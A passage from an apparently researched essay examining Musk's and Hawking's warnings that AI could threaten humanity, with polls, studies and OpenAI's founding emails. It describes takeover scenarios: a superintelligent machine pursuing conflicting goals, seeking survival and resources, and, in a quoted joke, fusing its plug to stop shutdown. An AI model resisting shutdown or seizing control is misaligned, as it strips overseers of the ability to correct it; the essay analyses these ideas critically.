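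The Monitor quoted a Mashable writer who wondered whether Musk's work on cars and spaceflight gave him "rare insight" into the future of AI. That work was a weak reason to believe him, since neither business had much to do with superintelligence. He did have some contact with the field as an investor in Vicarious, an AI company also backed by Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. In June 2014 he had told CNBC that he invested in such companies to keep an eye on them.

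The tweet also brought attention to the few people who studied the subject. *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a note from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found, reported that news outlets were commenting on how few such centres existed and naming Cambridge's and Bostrom's.

The investor Roger McNamee told CNBC that worrying about AI was irrelevant while the United States was starting wars it could not win. He thought there was a good chance people would pollute the Earth beyond repair long before anyone got AI to work. Like Bostrom's colleagues who feared nuclear war more, he was talking mainly about which disaster would come first.

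### From "potentially" to "by a lot"

Musk spoke more strongly at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium that October. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* reported that he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He also wanted governments to begin regulating AI.

Bill Gates supported Musk in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. According to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Gates expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. He thought that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk "and some others", and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. He did not mention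 nuclear weapons, so he endorsed Musk's worry but not his ranking of AI against them. Microsoft, which Gates had founded, was divided on the risk. Days earlier Eric Horvitz, a senior figure in its research arm, had said that he fundamentally did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*.

Musk offered a more careful nuclear analogy that spring, in a conversation with Gates and Robin Li, head of the Chinese internet company Baidu. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes his remark that in nuclear research "releasing the energy is easy" but containing it safely is very difficult. He concluded that people should put far more effort into making AI safe than into advancing it, because the worst outcome could be like a nuclear meltdown. Gates said he took the risk just as seriously.

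This analogy is better than the one in the tweet because it leads to advice about what to work on. But it understates the danger Bostrom had in mind, since a meltdown is a local disaster, after which engineers can try again.

Musk made the comparison most fully at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas, on 11 March 2018. He said the danger of AI was greater than that of nuclear warheads "by a lot". According to International Business Times, he argued that nobody would suggest letting anyone build nuclear warheads if they wanted to, and that AI was far more dangerous, so it was "insane" that no public body oversaw it. He added that he did not normally favour regulation.

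Musk was warning about digital superintelligence, not the AI of 2018. In remarks quoted by Syrmopoulos in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*, he said that narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was. He was therefore comparing existing warheads with a machine that did not exist, and his case for acting at once depended on that machine arriving before governments were ready. He correctly pointed out that experts had underestimated progress at the board game Go, but his own forecasts were unreliable too. According to Lepitak (2018), in *Elon Musk says AI threat greater than nuclear warheads*, he told the same audience that autonomous cars would be on the road by the following year.

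He also told them that a third world war was likely at some point. Since he still thought AI was the greater danger, he presumably meant that it would do worse damage, or damage that nobody could repair. This is the closest Musk came to explaining in what sense he thought AI was "more dangerous".

Musk's case for regulation does not depend on AI being more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Governments license medicines and inspect aircraft, which are much less dangerous than warheads, because they can seriously harm the public. If AI can do the same, that is reason enough for an oversight body. The comparison with warheads got him headlines, but it also invited people to argue about whether AI was worse than the bomb.

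Another speaker at the festival, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, argued that AI would do good only if people intended it to. Wiener's war-game machine is a fairly direct answer to this, since its programmers intended it to protect their country.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

By then Musk had also helped to found the AI laboratory OpenAI. The emails that led to it became public in a lawsuit, and a LessWrong user compiled them in *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v Altman*. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology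 belonged to the world.

In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan. In November Altman suggested bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and promised to provide whatever others did not. They announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

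Musk feared both superintelligence and who would own it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Two months later he wrote that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI because people should approach AI with caution and keep its power widely distributed, out of the control of any one company or person.

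Musk's draft of OpenAI's founding statement proposed to spread AI technology "as broadly as possible". This fits awkwardly with the comparison to nuclear weapons, which states try to keep in as few hands as possible. Greg Brockman, another founder, defended spreading the technology in March 2016 by arguing that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This resembles the argument that a balance of power keeps the peace. Such a balance might restrain a malicious owner if defence is roughly as easy as attack, but it doesn't help if none of the owners can control their machines.

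In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, a scientist who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, answered that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He wrote that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

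Critics charged that the people raising the alarm were also building the thing they feared. Commenters on the LessWrong archive blamed OpenAI's founders for intensifying a race in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition. In Bostrom's model of a race, each additional team increases the danger, which supports their criticism. Altman's defence was that somebody would build the technology anyway, so a careful builder was better than a careless one. Every competitor can make this argument, and each new competitor strengthens it for the next. Nobody can test whether Google would have gone more slowly without OpenAI.

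The charge is about what Musk did, and he could have been right about the danger even while adding to it. The dates also make it less likely that he was simply advertising, since he sent the tweet 16 months before OpenAI launched, though he had already invested in the AI company Vicarious.

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in 2017, resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February 2018, a month before his talk in Austin, and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it is one side's version. In May 2026 a jury rejected his $150 billion lawsuit over the company's departure from its original form (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

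### Zuckerberg's reply and the Luddite Award

Musk's remark about why he had created OpenAI was a response to Zuckerberg. A *New York Times* reporter had written to Musk's office that Zuckerberg, speaking in Germany, had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Zuckerberg thought dangerous AI was far-fetched and "much less likely than disasters due to widespread disease, violence, etc."

Musk and Zuckerberg argued more openly in July 2017. Musk had just warned a meeting of US state governors about AI, complaining that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. In a live Facebook broadcast, Zuckerberg said he did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called this "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk, but Musk replied that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".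 Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) noted that Zuckerberg soon mentioned an award-winning paper by Facebook's AI researchers, as if to prove Musk wrong.

Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg gave much of an argument. Zuckerberg expected AI to improve people's lives in many ways over the next five to ten years, according to ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI*. Musk was worried about superintelligence, a concern Gates had put a few decades away. Both could easily have been right, because they were talking about different periods. Both also had money at stake; Facebook, for example, was investing heavily in AI.

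The mockery had started earlier, in December 2015, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published the nominees for its annual award named after Ned Ludd, the legendary leader of English machine-breakers. ITIF (2015) described the ten nominees as the year's "worst innovation killers". They included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, and states that had banned red light cameras. The alarmists won the public vote with 27 per cent, and ITIF (2016) named Musk and Stephen Hawking when it announced the result. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said neither was personally a Luddite, but they had done the public a disservice by "demonizing AI in the popular imagination".

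An open vote on a think tank's website is weak evidence of public opinion, and nearly three-quarters of these voters chose something else. ITIF predicted that talk of doom would frighten policymakers and the public, and so reduce investment in AI. Atkinson acknowledged the irony that hardly anyone was investing as much in AI research as Musk. But ten days before ITIF published its nominees, the same fear had helped to launch a laboratory with a promise of $1 billion.

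### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Newspapers had begun to discuss the loss of control over AI more often before Musk or Hawking spoke, although ITIF blamed the two men for hysteria. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the best evidence. Horvitz was not a neutral observer, since he was the Microsoft researcher who had disagreed with Gates, but other people made most of the judgements in the study.

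The two researchers collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all, and kept the just over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned artificial intelligence or robots. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and mark which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the fears was "loss of control" of powerful AI systems.

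The workers sometimes disagreed, so Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many votes a label needed. They checked one category, military uses of AI, by hand. Requiring two votes out of three eliminated false labels but missed 41 per cent of the real cases. Accepting a single vote kept those cases, but about one label in five was wrong. They chose the single vote because many of the fears were rare.

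Coverage of AI rose sharply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s by the end of the period. One example is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control. Musk and Hawking therefore joined an existing trend, though they may well have strengthened it.

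The tripling is based on small counts. The workers found 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, less than 3 per cent of the paragraphs. If the error rate was the same as for military uses, about 190 of them were real, or roughly six a year. One newspaper is also an imperfect guide to public opinion. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise. This is some further evidence, but a program trained on the *Times* will mostly detect fears expressed in words like the newspaper's.

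### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

ITIF complained that the warnings distracted people from the benefits of AI. A more serious complaint is that they distract from its present harms. The researcher Kate Crawford made it in a 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She named Musk and Bostrom, and called the worry about superintelligence a distraction from algorithms that were already worsening sexism and racism at work, at home and in the courts. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the same argument and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive.

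*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the claims in one common version of the complaint, that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, and that these draw attention away from present harms. Hype and investment might instead cause the talk of extinction. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT attracted interest and money after its release in late 2022, and the rapid development that followed may have made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did create hype, the hype would not necessarily make anyone neglect present harms.

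Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

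The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they increased the rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points, but in the third experiment this effect was smaller and no longer clear. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

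One result did fit the complaint. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment showed no such effect, so the earlier result was probably chance.

These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants rated each risk separately and didn't have to choose between them, as a legislature with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant to give must do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings therefore leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Crawford had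 complained about these effects, writing that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of coverage.

### American opinion in 2026

By 2026 Americans were far more worried about AI than when the *Times* study ended. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared only surveys that had recruited people at random, because polls of volunteers can be badly misleading. The five surveys came from different organisations and used different questions, and all found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

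Musk's warnings do not explain very well when public concern about AI rose. In 2021, when Pew Research Center first asked, 37 per cent of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 38 per cent in 2022, rose to 52 per cent in 2023, and has barely changed since. Nearly all of the increase came in the year after the release of ChatGPT, when millions of people could try a capable AI system. AI scientists also issued new warnings in 2023, and the poll does not show how much each contributed.

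Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In total, 73 per cent were concerned, with 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. A person who thinks the chance is only one in a hundred could reasonably be somewhat concerned. The question also did not compare AI with nuclear war, so the poll does not measure how many Americans would agree with Musk's tweet.

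Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 per cent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger Musk and Bostrom had described. In the same poll, 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is close to the oversight Musk called for in Austin. But 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who now include Musk.

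## Stephen Hawking's statements, 2014 to 2018

Hawking, a physicist known for his work on black holes, began warning about AI a few months before Musk's tweet and continued, often in the same words, until his death in March 2018. He took most of his argument from other people.

### The article of spring 2014

In spring 2014 *The Independent* published an article that Hawking had written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking, though the line below it credited "a group of leading scientists". The film *Transcendence* was then in cinemas, and the four thought it would tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that this might be "our worst mistake in history".

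Hawking and his co-authors sorted the dangers by how soon each might arrive. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. After that, AI might bring both great wealth and great upheaval to the economy. Further ahead, they saw no fundamental limit to what AI could achieve, because no law of physics stops particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain. Such a machine might go through the intelligence explosion that Good had described, then outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not even understand. They wrote that the effect of AI would depend at first on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

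Hawking reused parts of this article for the rest of his life, including the claim that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" but might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks.

Hawking and three other scientists also compared advanced AI to the arrival of aliens. If a superior civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, they argued, people would not simply wait, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the risks of AI. This is a good argument for preparing early. But the four scientists did not discuss whether to delay building advanced AI or not build it at all, a choice people would not have about the aliens' arrival.

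### The BBC interview

Hawking made his best-known statement about AI in December 2014, when the BBC asked him about his new communication system. Intel had developed it with help from the British company Swiftkey, whose software learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. Hawking said this kind of primitive AI had been very useful, but he feared the consequences of creating something that could match or surpass people. He warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

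The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also gave the opposite view. Rollo Carpenter, who created Cleverbot, a program that learns to chat from its past conversations, believed people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time" and that it would solve many of the world's problems. He expected full AI within a few decades. He said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than people would help them infinitely, ignore them or conceivably destroy them, but he was betting AI would be a force for good.

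Carpenter and Hawking both thought full AI was possible and that it might destroy humanity. They disagreed about how long people could stay in control of it, and neither gave much evidence for his view.

### "Competence", not malice

Hawking explained himself better in October 2015, in written answers to Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the answers. A teacher of AI had complained that students kept raising the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. The teacher thought that software has no motives or evil intentions, and that the real danger is that it ruthlessly optimises whatever function people have written. Hawking replied that the media often misrepresented what people like him had said, and that the real risk "isn't malice but competence".

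Hawking gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has to flood an area with an anthill in it. This person does not hate ants, but the ants drown anyway. Hawking argued that a superintelligent machine would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals did not match theirs. This is a short version of Bostrom's argument. Searle's objection that machines have no desires does not apply to it, because the ants drown whatever the person in charge feels about them.

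A biologist asked why a machine that had not evolved to reproduce would compete with people. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could in principle have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and said that an extremely intelligent machine would "probably" try to survive and gain resources, an idea Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

Hawking told one questioner that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that people should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or would not happen in their lifetime. On jobs, he thought the outcome would depend on how people distributed what the machines produced. Everyone could live in luxury if they shared the wealth, but most people could end up poor if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against sharing it. He added that technology so far seemed to be increasing inequality.

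The full headline of *Stephen Hawking*, The Independent's news report on these answers, included the claim that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever". But Hawking had used the ants to describe a position people should avoid, and had asked the teacher to encourage students to think about making AI beneficial. The line under the headline was fairer, quoting his view that AI was likely to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity".

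### The Cambridge speech

Hawking used almost the same phrase in October 2016, near the end of a short speech in Cambridge. He was opening a research centre on the future of intelligence, and welcomed it as a change from studying history, which he called "mostly the history of stupidity". The full transcript is in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

He began with the possible benefits, saying that AI might help undo some of the damage industry had done to nature and help end disease and poverty. He then warned of autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and economic disruption. The last danger he named, and the only one that requires a machine people cannot control, was that AI might develop a will of its own that conflicted with theirs.

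Hawking had become surer that the outcome would be extreme. In 2014 he and his co-authors had called AI "potentially" the best or worst thing to happen to humanity. He said in 2015 that it was "likely" to be one or the other, and in Cambridge that it "will be", though he added that nobody yet knew which. He gave no reason to rule out a mixed outcome, in which AI did a great deal of good and some serious harm, as electricity and the car have.

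### March 2017: aggression and world government

In March 2017 Hawking told *The Times* about a different danger, human aggression. He argued that evolution made people aggressive because aggression helped them survive, but that technology had since advanced so fast that this aggression "may destroy us all by nuclear or biological war" (Sulleyman, 2017, *Without a 'world government' technology will destroy us, says Stephen Hawking*). Hawking thought people had to control the instinct by reason. He suggested that "some form of world government" might help, but worried that it could become a tyranny. He still called himself an optimist.

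Hawking had said much the same in February 2015, when the winner of a tourism contest asked him during a tour of London's Science Museum which human failing he would most like to correct. He chose aggression, according to Live Science's *Stephen Hawking Thinks These 3 Things Could Destroy Humanity*, and added that a major nuclear war would probably end civilisation and could wipe out the human race. Less than three months earlier, he had told the BBC that AI could also wipe out the human race.

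Hawking was describing the danger of people fighting each other with weapons, but RT's *Stephen Hawking calls for 'world government' to stop robot apocalypse* presented the *Times* interview as a warning about robots. RT's version had some basis, since *Stephen Hawking Says Human Nature Might Finally 'Destroy Us All'* (Abramson, 2017) also mentions AI among the threats that a world government might combat. However, Abramson's headline blames human nature, as Hawking did.

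### April 2017: the Beijing address

The next month Hawking gave the opening speech by video at the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing, a large annual event. The South China Morning Post (2017) noted that Chinese technology companies were devoting large resources to competing with Western rivals in AI. The full English text of his speech, with his answers to questions, is in *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017), published by the Chinese science outlet 知识分子 ("intellectuals").

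The address was much longer than the Cambridge speech, and more technical. Hawking said existing methods of directing AI, such as reinforcement learning, were inadequate for the control problem, and called for research to find a solution and confirm that it worked. He said people should perhaps "all stop for a moment" and work on making AI beneficial as well as more capable.

He also spoke about AI and nuclear weapons in a single passage. He recalled saying that full AI could end the human race, and gave "the ultimate use of powerful autonomous weapons" as an example. He then expressed support for the United Nations negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons. He said that nine states had about 14,000 nuclear weapons and that the worst hazard was a nuclear winter, "potentially killing most people on earth". He added that scientists had a special responsibility for these weapons because scientists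 had invented them.

Hawking did not conclude that AI was a more severe danger than nuclear war, although his words, read literally, imply it, since AI could end the human race while nuclear war could kill most people. His example of autonomous weapons complicates that reading. The machine he described to the BBC in 2014 would improve itself until people could not compete, but an autonomous weapon could be no smarter than a dog and still kill whomever its owners chose. A war fought with such weapons would have more in common with the nuclear war he went on to describe than with a machine takeover.

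The last questioner asked whether humanity had created any challenges that could lead to its extinction. Hawking said yes and listed overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water. He left out AI, though he had just spent most of his address on it. This was a short answer to a musician's question, so the omission may mean little, but he is unlikely to have forgotten AI if he thought it was clearly the greatest danger.

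*Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported his warning that AI might "conceivably destroy" humankind. In Beijing, Hawking said that people could not know whether AI would infinitely help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them, which is almost exactly what Carpenter had told the BBC. Hawking also repeated Carpenter's expectation that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time", but attributed it to unnamed "others" and said he was not so sure. Hawking, or somebody who helped him with the text, had apparently worked from the BBC's report.

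### The *Wired* interview

That autumn Hawking told *Wired* that he feared AI might "replace humans altogether", as The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* reported. He argued that since people design computer viruses, somebody will design AI that improves and copies itself. He said this AI would be a new form of life that outperforms humans.

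In this version of the argument, it is enough that one person among billions wants to build such a machine, much as Joy had feared, even if nobody makes a mistake. The comparison with viruses is weak, however, because a teenager with a laptop can write a virus, while a machine that outperforms people may need resources that only a few companies and governments have. In that case, their decisions would matter much more.

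A week later, Detrick (2017) reported Hawking's fear as a prediction, writing in *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* that Hawking had told *Wired* he thought AI would eventually replace humans entirely.

### The Lisbon speech and the "worst event"

On 6 November 2017 Hawking spoke at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. The journalist Lucy Ingham heard the speech and quoted most of it. She wrote in *The Rise of Powerful AI* that headlines had been full of Hawking's predictions of doom, but that his view was more balanced.

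Little of the speech was new. Nearly everything Hawking said about AI's benefits and dangers closely matched his Cambridge speech of the year before, and much of the rest, including his remarks on European proposals to regulate robots, came from his Beijing talk.

| What Hawking said in Lisbon | Earlier source | What he changed |
|---|---|---|
| Creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst | The 2014 article, then Cambridge | "The last" became "the worst" |
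| Computers can in theory match and exceed human intelligence | Cambridge | Very little |
| AI brings autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many | Cambridge | Very little |
| AI could develop a will in conflict with people's | Cambridge | He added "and which could destroy us" |
| AI may help people, ignore them or destroy them | Carpenter, quoted by the BBC in 2014, then Beijing | He presented it as his own view |
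| Clever machines could swiftly destroy millions of jobs | The BBC reporter's summary of others' concerns in 2014, then Beijing | Very little |
| Powerful AI will prove to be either the best thing in human history or the worst | Cambridge, then Beijing | Nothing |

Hawking's new material included the advice that controlling AI would take "best practice and effective management" at every stage of its development. He also said he was an optimist and believed people could create AI that worked in harmony with them.

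The news agency UPI began its report with Hawking's warning that AI could be the "worst event in the history of our civilization", but left out his statement that it could be the biggest. The report did mention possible cures for diseases and, further down, his usual line that AI would prove either the best thing in human history or the worst. But anyone who stopped after the first sentence would have mistaken a warning about one possible outcome for Hawking's whole opinion. UPI didn't have to shorten the quotation, since Detrick's article for *Fortune* began with the full version, including "We just don't know".

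The phrase that reporters picked out was also milder than the one it replaced. The "last" event in the history of civilisation would end it, while the "worst" could be a terrible war or a collapse from which people later recovered, which would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Hawking may have changed the word only for effect, and he said in the same speech that AI could destroy people. Still, someone who had followed him since 2014 would have had no reason to think he had become more alarmed.

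The press distorted Hawking's views mostly by quoting him selectively. He did say that AI could end the human race and could be the worst event in history, and he must have known which of his sentences would be quoted most widely. But the press tended to omit the conditions he attached, such as "unless we learn how to prepare for, and avoid, the potential risks".

### *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*

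Hawking was still working on his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, when he died. According to the publisher's note, the book draws on his archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and his colleagues, family and estate helped to complete it. Much of the AI chapter in Hawking (2018) is earlier material, including the alien and ant analogies and Carpenter's remark about a "decently long time".

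Hawking forecast in the chapter that computers would probably overtake people in intelligence within the next hundred years if they kept doubling their speed and memory every 18 months. He was much less definite in an earlier chapter, where he wrote that this doubling had already begun to slow, that present computers were less complex than an earthworm's brain, and that little of the great change he expected would happen within a century. He may have written the two passages many years apart.

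He also grouped AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology. He argued that people made repeated mistakes with fire before inventing the fire extinguisher, but should "get things right the first time" with these more powerful technologies because they may have only one chance. Bostrom makes the same point about superintelligence. It applies less well to nuclear weapons, because people have made serious mistakes with them and have so far been able to learn from some of those mistakes.

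At the end of the chapter, Hawking considered whether people could always pull the plug. He answered with an old joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and it replies "There is now" and fuses the plug.

### The argument in three steps

Hawking made the same argument across these statements. He held that brains are physical, so computers can match and then exceed them. A machine better than humans at designing AI could redesign itself far faster than evolution changes humans. Its aims might then conflict with those of humans, who would be too far behind to stop it.

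Hawking gave two arguments for the first step. In the book, he wrote that an earthworm's brain works in much the same way as a computer, and that evolution implies no qualitative difference between a worm's brain and a person's. But evolution could produce a difference in kind out of many small changes, as steady cooling turns water into ice. His second argument, from physics, is better. Human brains exist, so at least one arrangement of matter has human intelligence, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had found the best one possible. This shows that greater intelligence is possible, but not that engineers can build it or when they might.

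In Beijing, Hawking said that computer victories at chess and Go showed there was no essential difference between brains and computers, and that his colleague Roger Penrose disagreed. Penrose has long argued that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can reproduce. Most scientists who study the brain doubt this, but computer victories at Go don't settle the question, because Penrose never denied that computers could play games.

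The second step faces the same objection as Good's intelligence explosion, that improvements may become harder to find. Hawking's contrast between fast machines and slow evolution does not answer this objection. It also understates how quickly people can change, since they can learn and build tools without evolving. In the book, Hawking predicted that people would redesign human DNA, and wrote that humans needed to become more complex to keep biological systems ahead of electronic ones. But he expected this redesign within a thousand years and the overtaking by computers within a hundred, so the improved humans could easily arrive too late.

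Hawking gave the least support to the third step. He said a machine's aims "could" conflict with people's but never estimated how likely this was. The phrase "a will of its own" weakens the argument further, because it suggests the kind of conscious ambition that he had told the teacher on Reddit not to worry about. The ants are a better illustration, although they had no part in making the engineer who floods them, whereas people will make the machine and can try to give it suitable aims. That advantage depends on how well people can tell whether they have succeeded, a problem Bostrom spent much of his book on.

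### Whether Hawking ranked AI above nuclear weapons

Hawking did not rank AI above nuclear weapons in any of these statements. In his only direct ranking of nuclear war, in the chapter of his last book about survival on Earth, he called it "still probably the greatest threat to humanity at the present time". He thought Russia and the United States were less trigger-happy than before, but that an accident could still start a war, terrorists could get hold of a weapon, and the risk would grow as more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

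Hawking qualified his statement with "at the present time" and added that the nuclear threat might decrease with time while other threats developed. He could therefore consistently have expected AI to become the greater danger later, but he did not say so. The chapter is not consistent about present threats. In a question and answer at its end, he named an asteroid collision as the biggest threat to the planet's future and runaway climate change as a more immediate one, and did not mention nuclear war.

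Many people would have seen only that second answer. De Haldevang (2018), in *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens*, listed an asteroid collision and climate change as the book's biggest threats to Earth. The article reported Hawking's view that either nuclear war or an environmental disaster would cripple the planet within 1,000 years, but not his view that nuclear war was probably already the greatest threat.

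Hawking's statements about how severe each disaster would be don't establish a ranking either. In Beijing he said that a nuclear war might kill most people. In the book he wrote that the world's stockpiles were enough to kill everybody "several times over", a much stronger claim than most research on nuclear winter supports. If he believed that both AI and nuclear war could cause extinction, the comparison would depend on which was more likely, and he gave no probability for either.

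### A physicist's standing

Hawking's fame brought warnings about AI a large audience, and some people thought it was the only reason anyone listened. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) asked whether doomsday headlines could substitute for deep knowledge of a subject. It quoted the science writer Michael Brooks, who had reviewed Hawking's last book for the *New Statesman* and found its remarks on AI "curiously prosaic".

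Mind Matters was not neutral, since the centre that publishes it is committed to "human exceptionalism". It claimed that people cannot, by definition, design an intelligence greater than their own. Hawking had answered this on Reddit by pointing out that humans are cleverer than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was cleverer than his parents. Neither example involves design, so Samuel's checkers program, which beat the man who wrote it, is a better answer. Mind Matters was more convincing when it complained that celebrities who predict disaster seldom engage with technical objections.

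Others treated Hawking's fame as evidence for his warnings. In October 2018, a column in The Washington Times (2018) summarized his book as a warning that intelligent machines would "soon rule", and said readers should not laugh because many people had regarded Hawking as "the smartest guy in the world". Hawking had not written that machines would soon rule, and skill at physics is a poor reason to trust someone's forecasts about computers.

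In 2015 Bostrom complained to Khatchadourian about the cranks who had occupied the subject, adding "a retired physicist no longer able to do serious work" who would write a popular book and "pontificate". He did not name Hawking, but it is hard to read the remark without thinking of him, especially as Hawking was among Bostrom's most famous allies. The description did not really fit Hawking, since he was still director of research in his Cambridge department when he co-wrote the 2014 article.

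The physicist Kip Thorne, a close friend of Hawking, wrote the introduction to Hawking's last book. He divided its ten questions into six that Hawking could answer from his own science and four, including whether AI will outsmart people, whose answers "cannot possibly be rooted solidly in his science". Thorne still found wisdom in Hawking's answers.

The complaint about Hawking's standing is not a serious one, because he gave reasons that people could judge for themselves and had borrowed most of them from people who knew the field. Russell, one of his co-authors in 2014, had co-written a textbook on AI. The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, welcomed the BBC interview because it came from someone so credible, but pointed out that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, had given a similar warning in 1967. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future,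 but he thought that they would arrive suddenly, perhaps only a month or so after a time when nobody had any serious experience of them, and that many people should think hard about the dangers before then.

Experts disagreed, so deferring to them would not have settled the matter either. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that quite a few considered warnings like Hawking's to be needless fear-mongering, and worried that far-fetched stories about a takeover would distort the public's view of AI. Hawking's training was most relevant to the claim that no law of physics rules out a superintelligent machine. He had no more authority than any other careful reader of Good and Omohundro on whether such a machine would improve itself quickly or turn against people.

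## The objections of AI researchers, and Stuart Russell's replies

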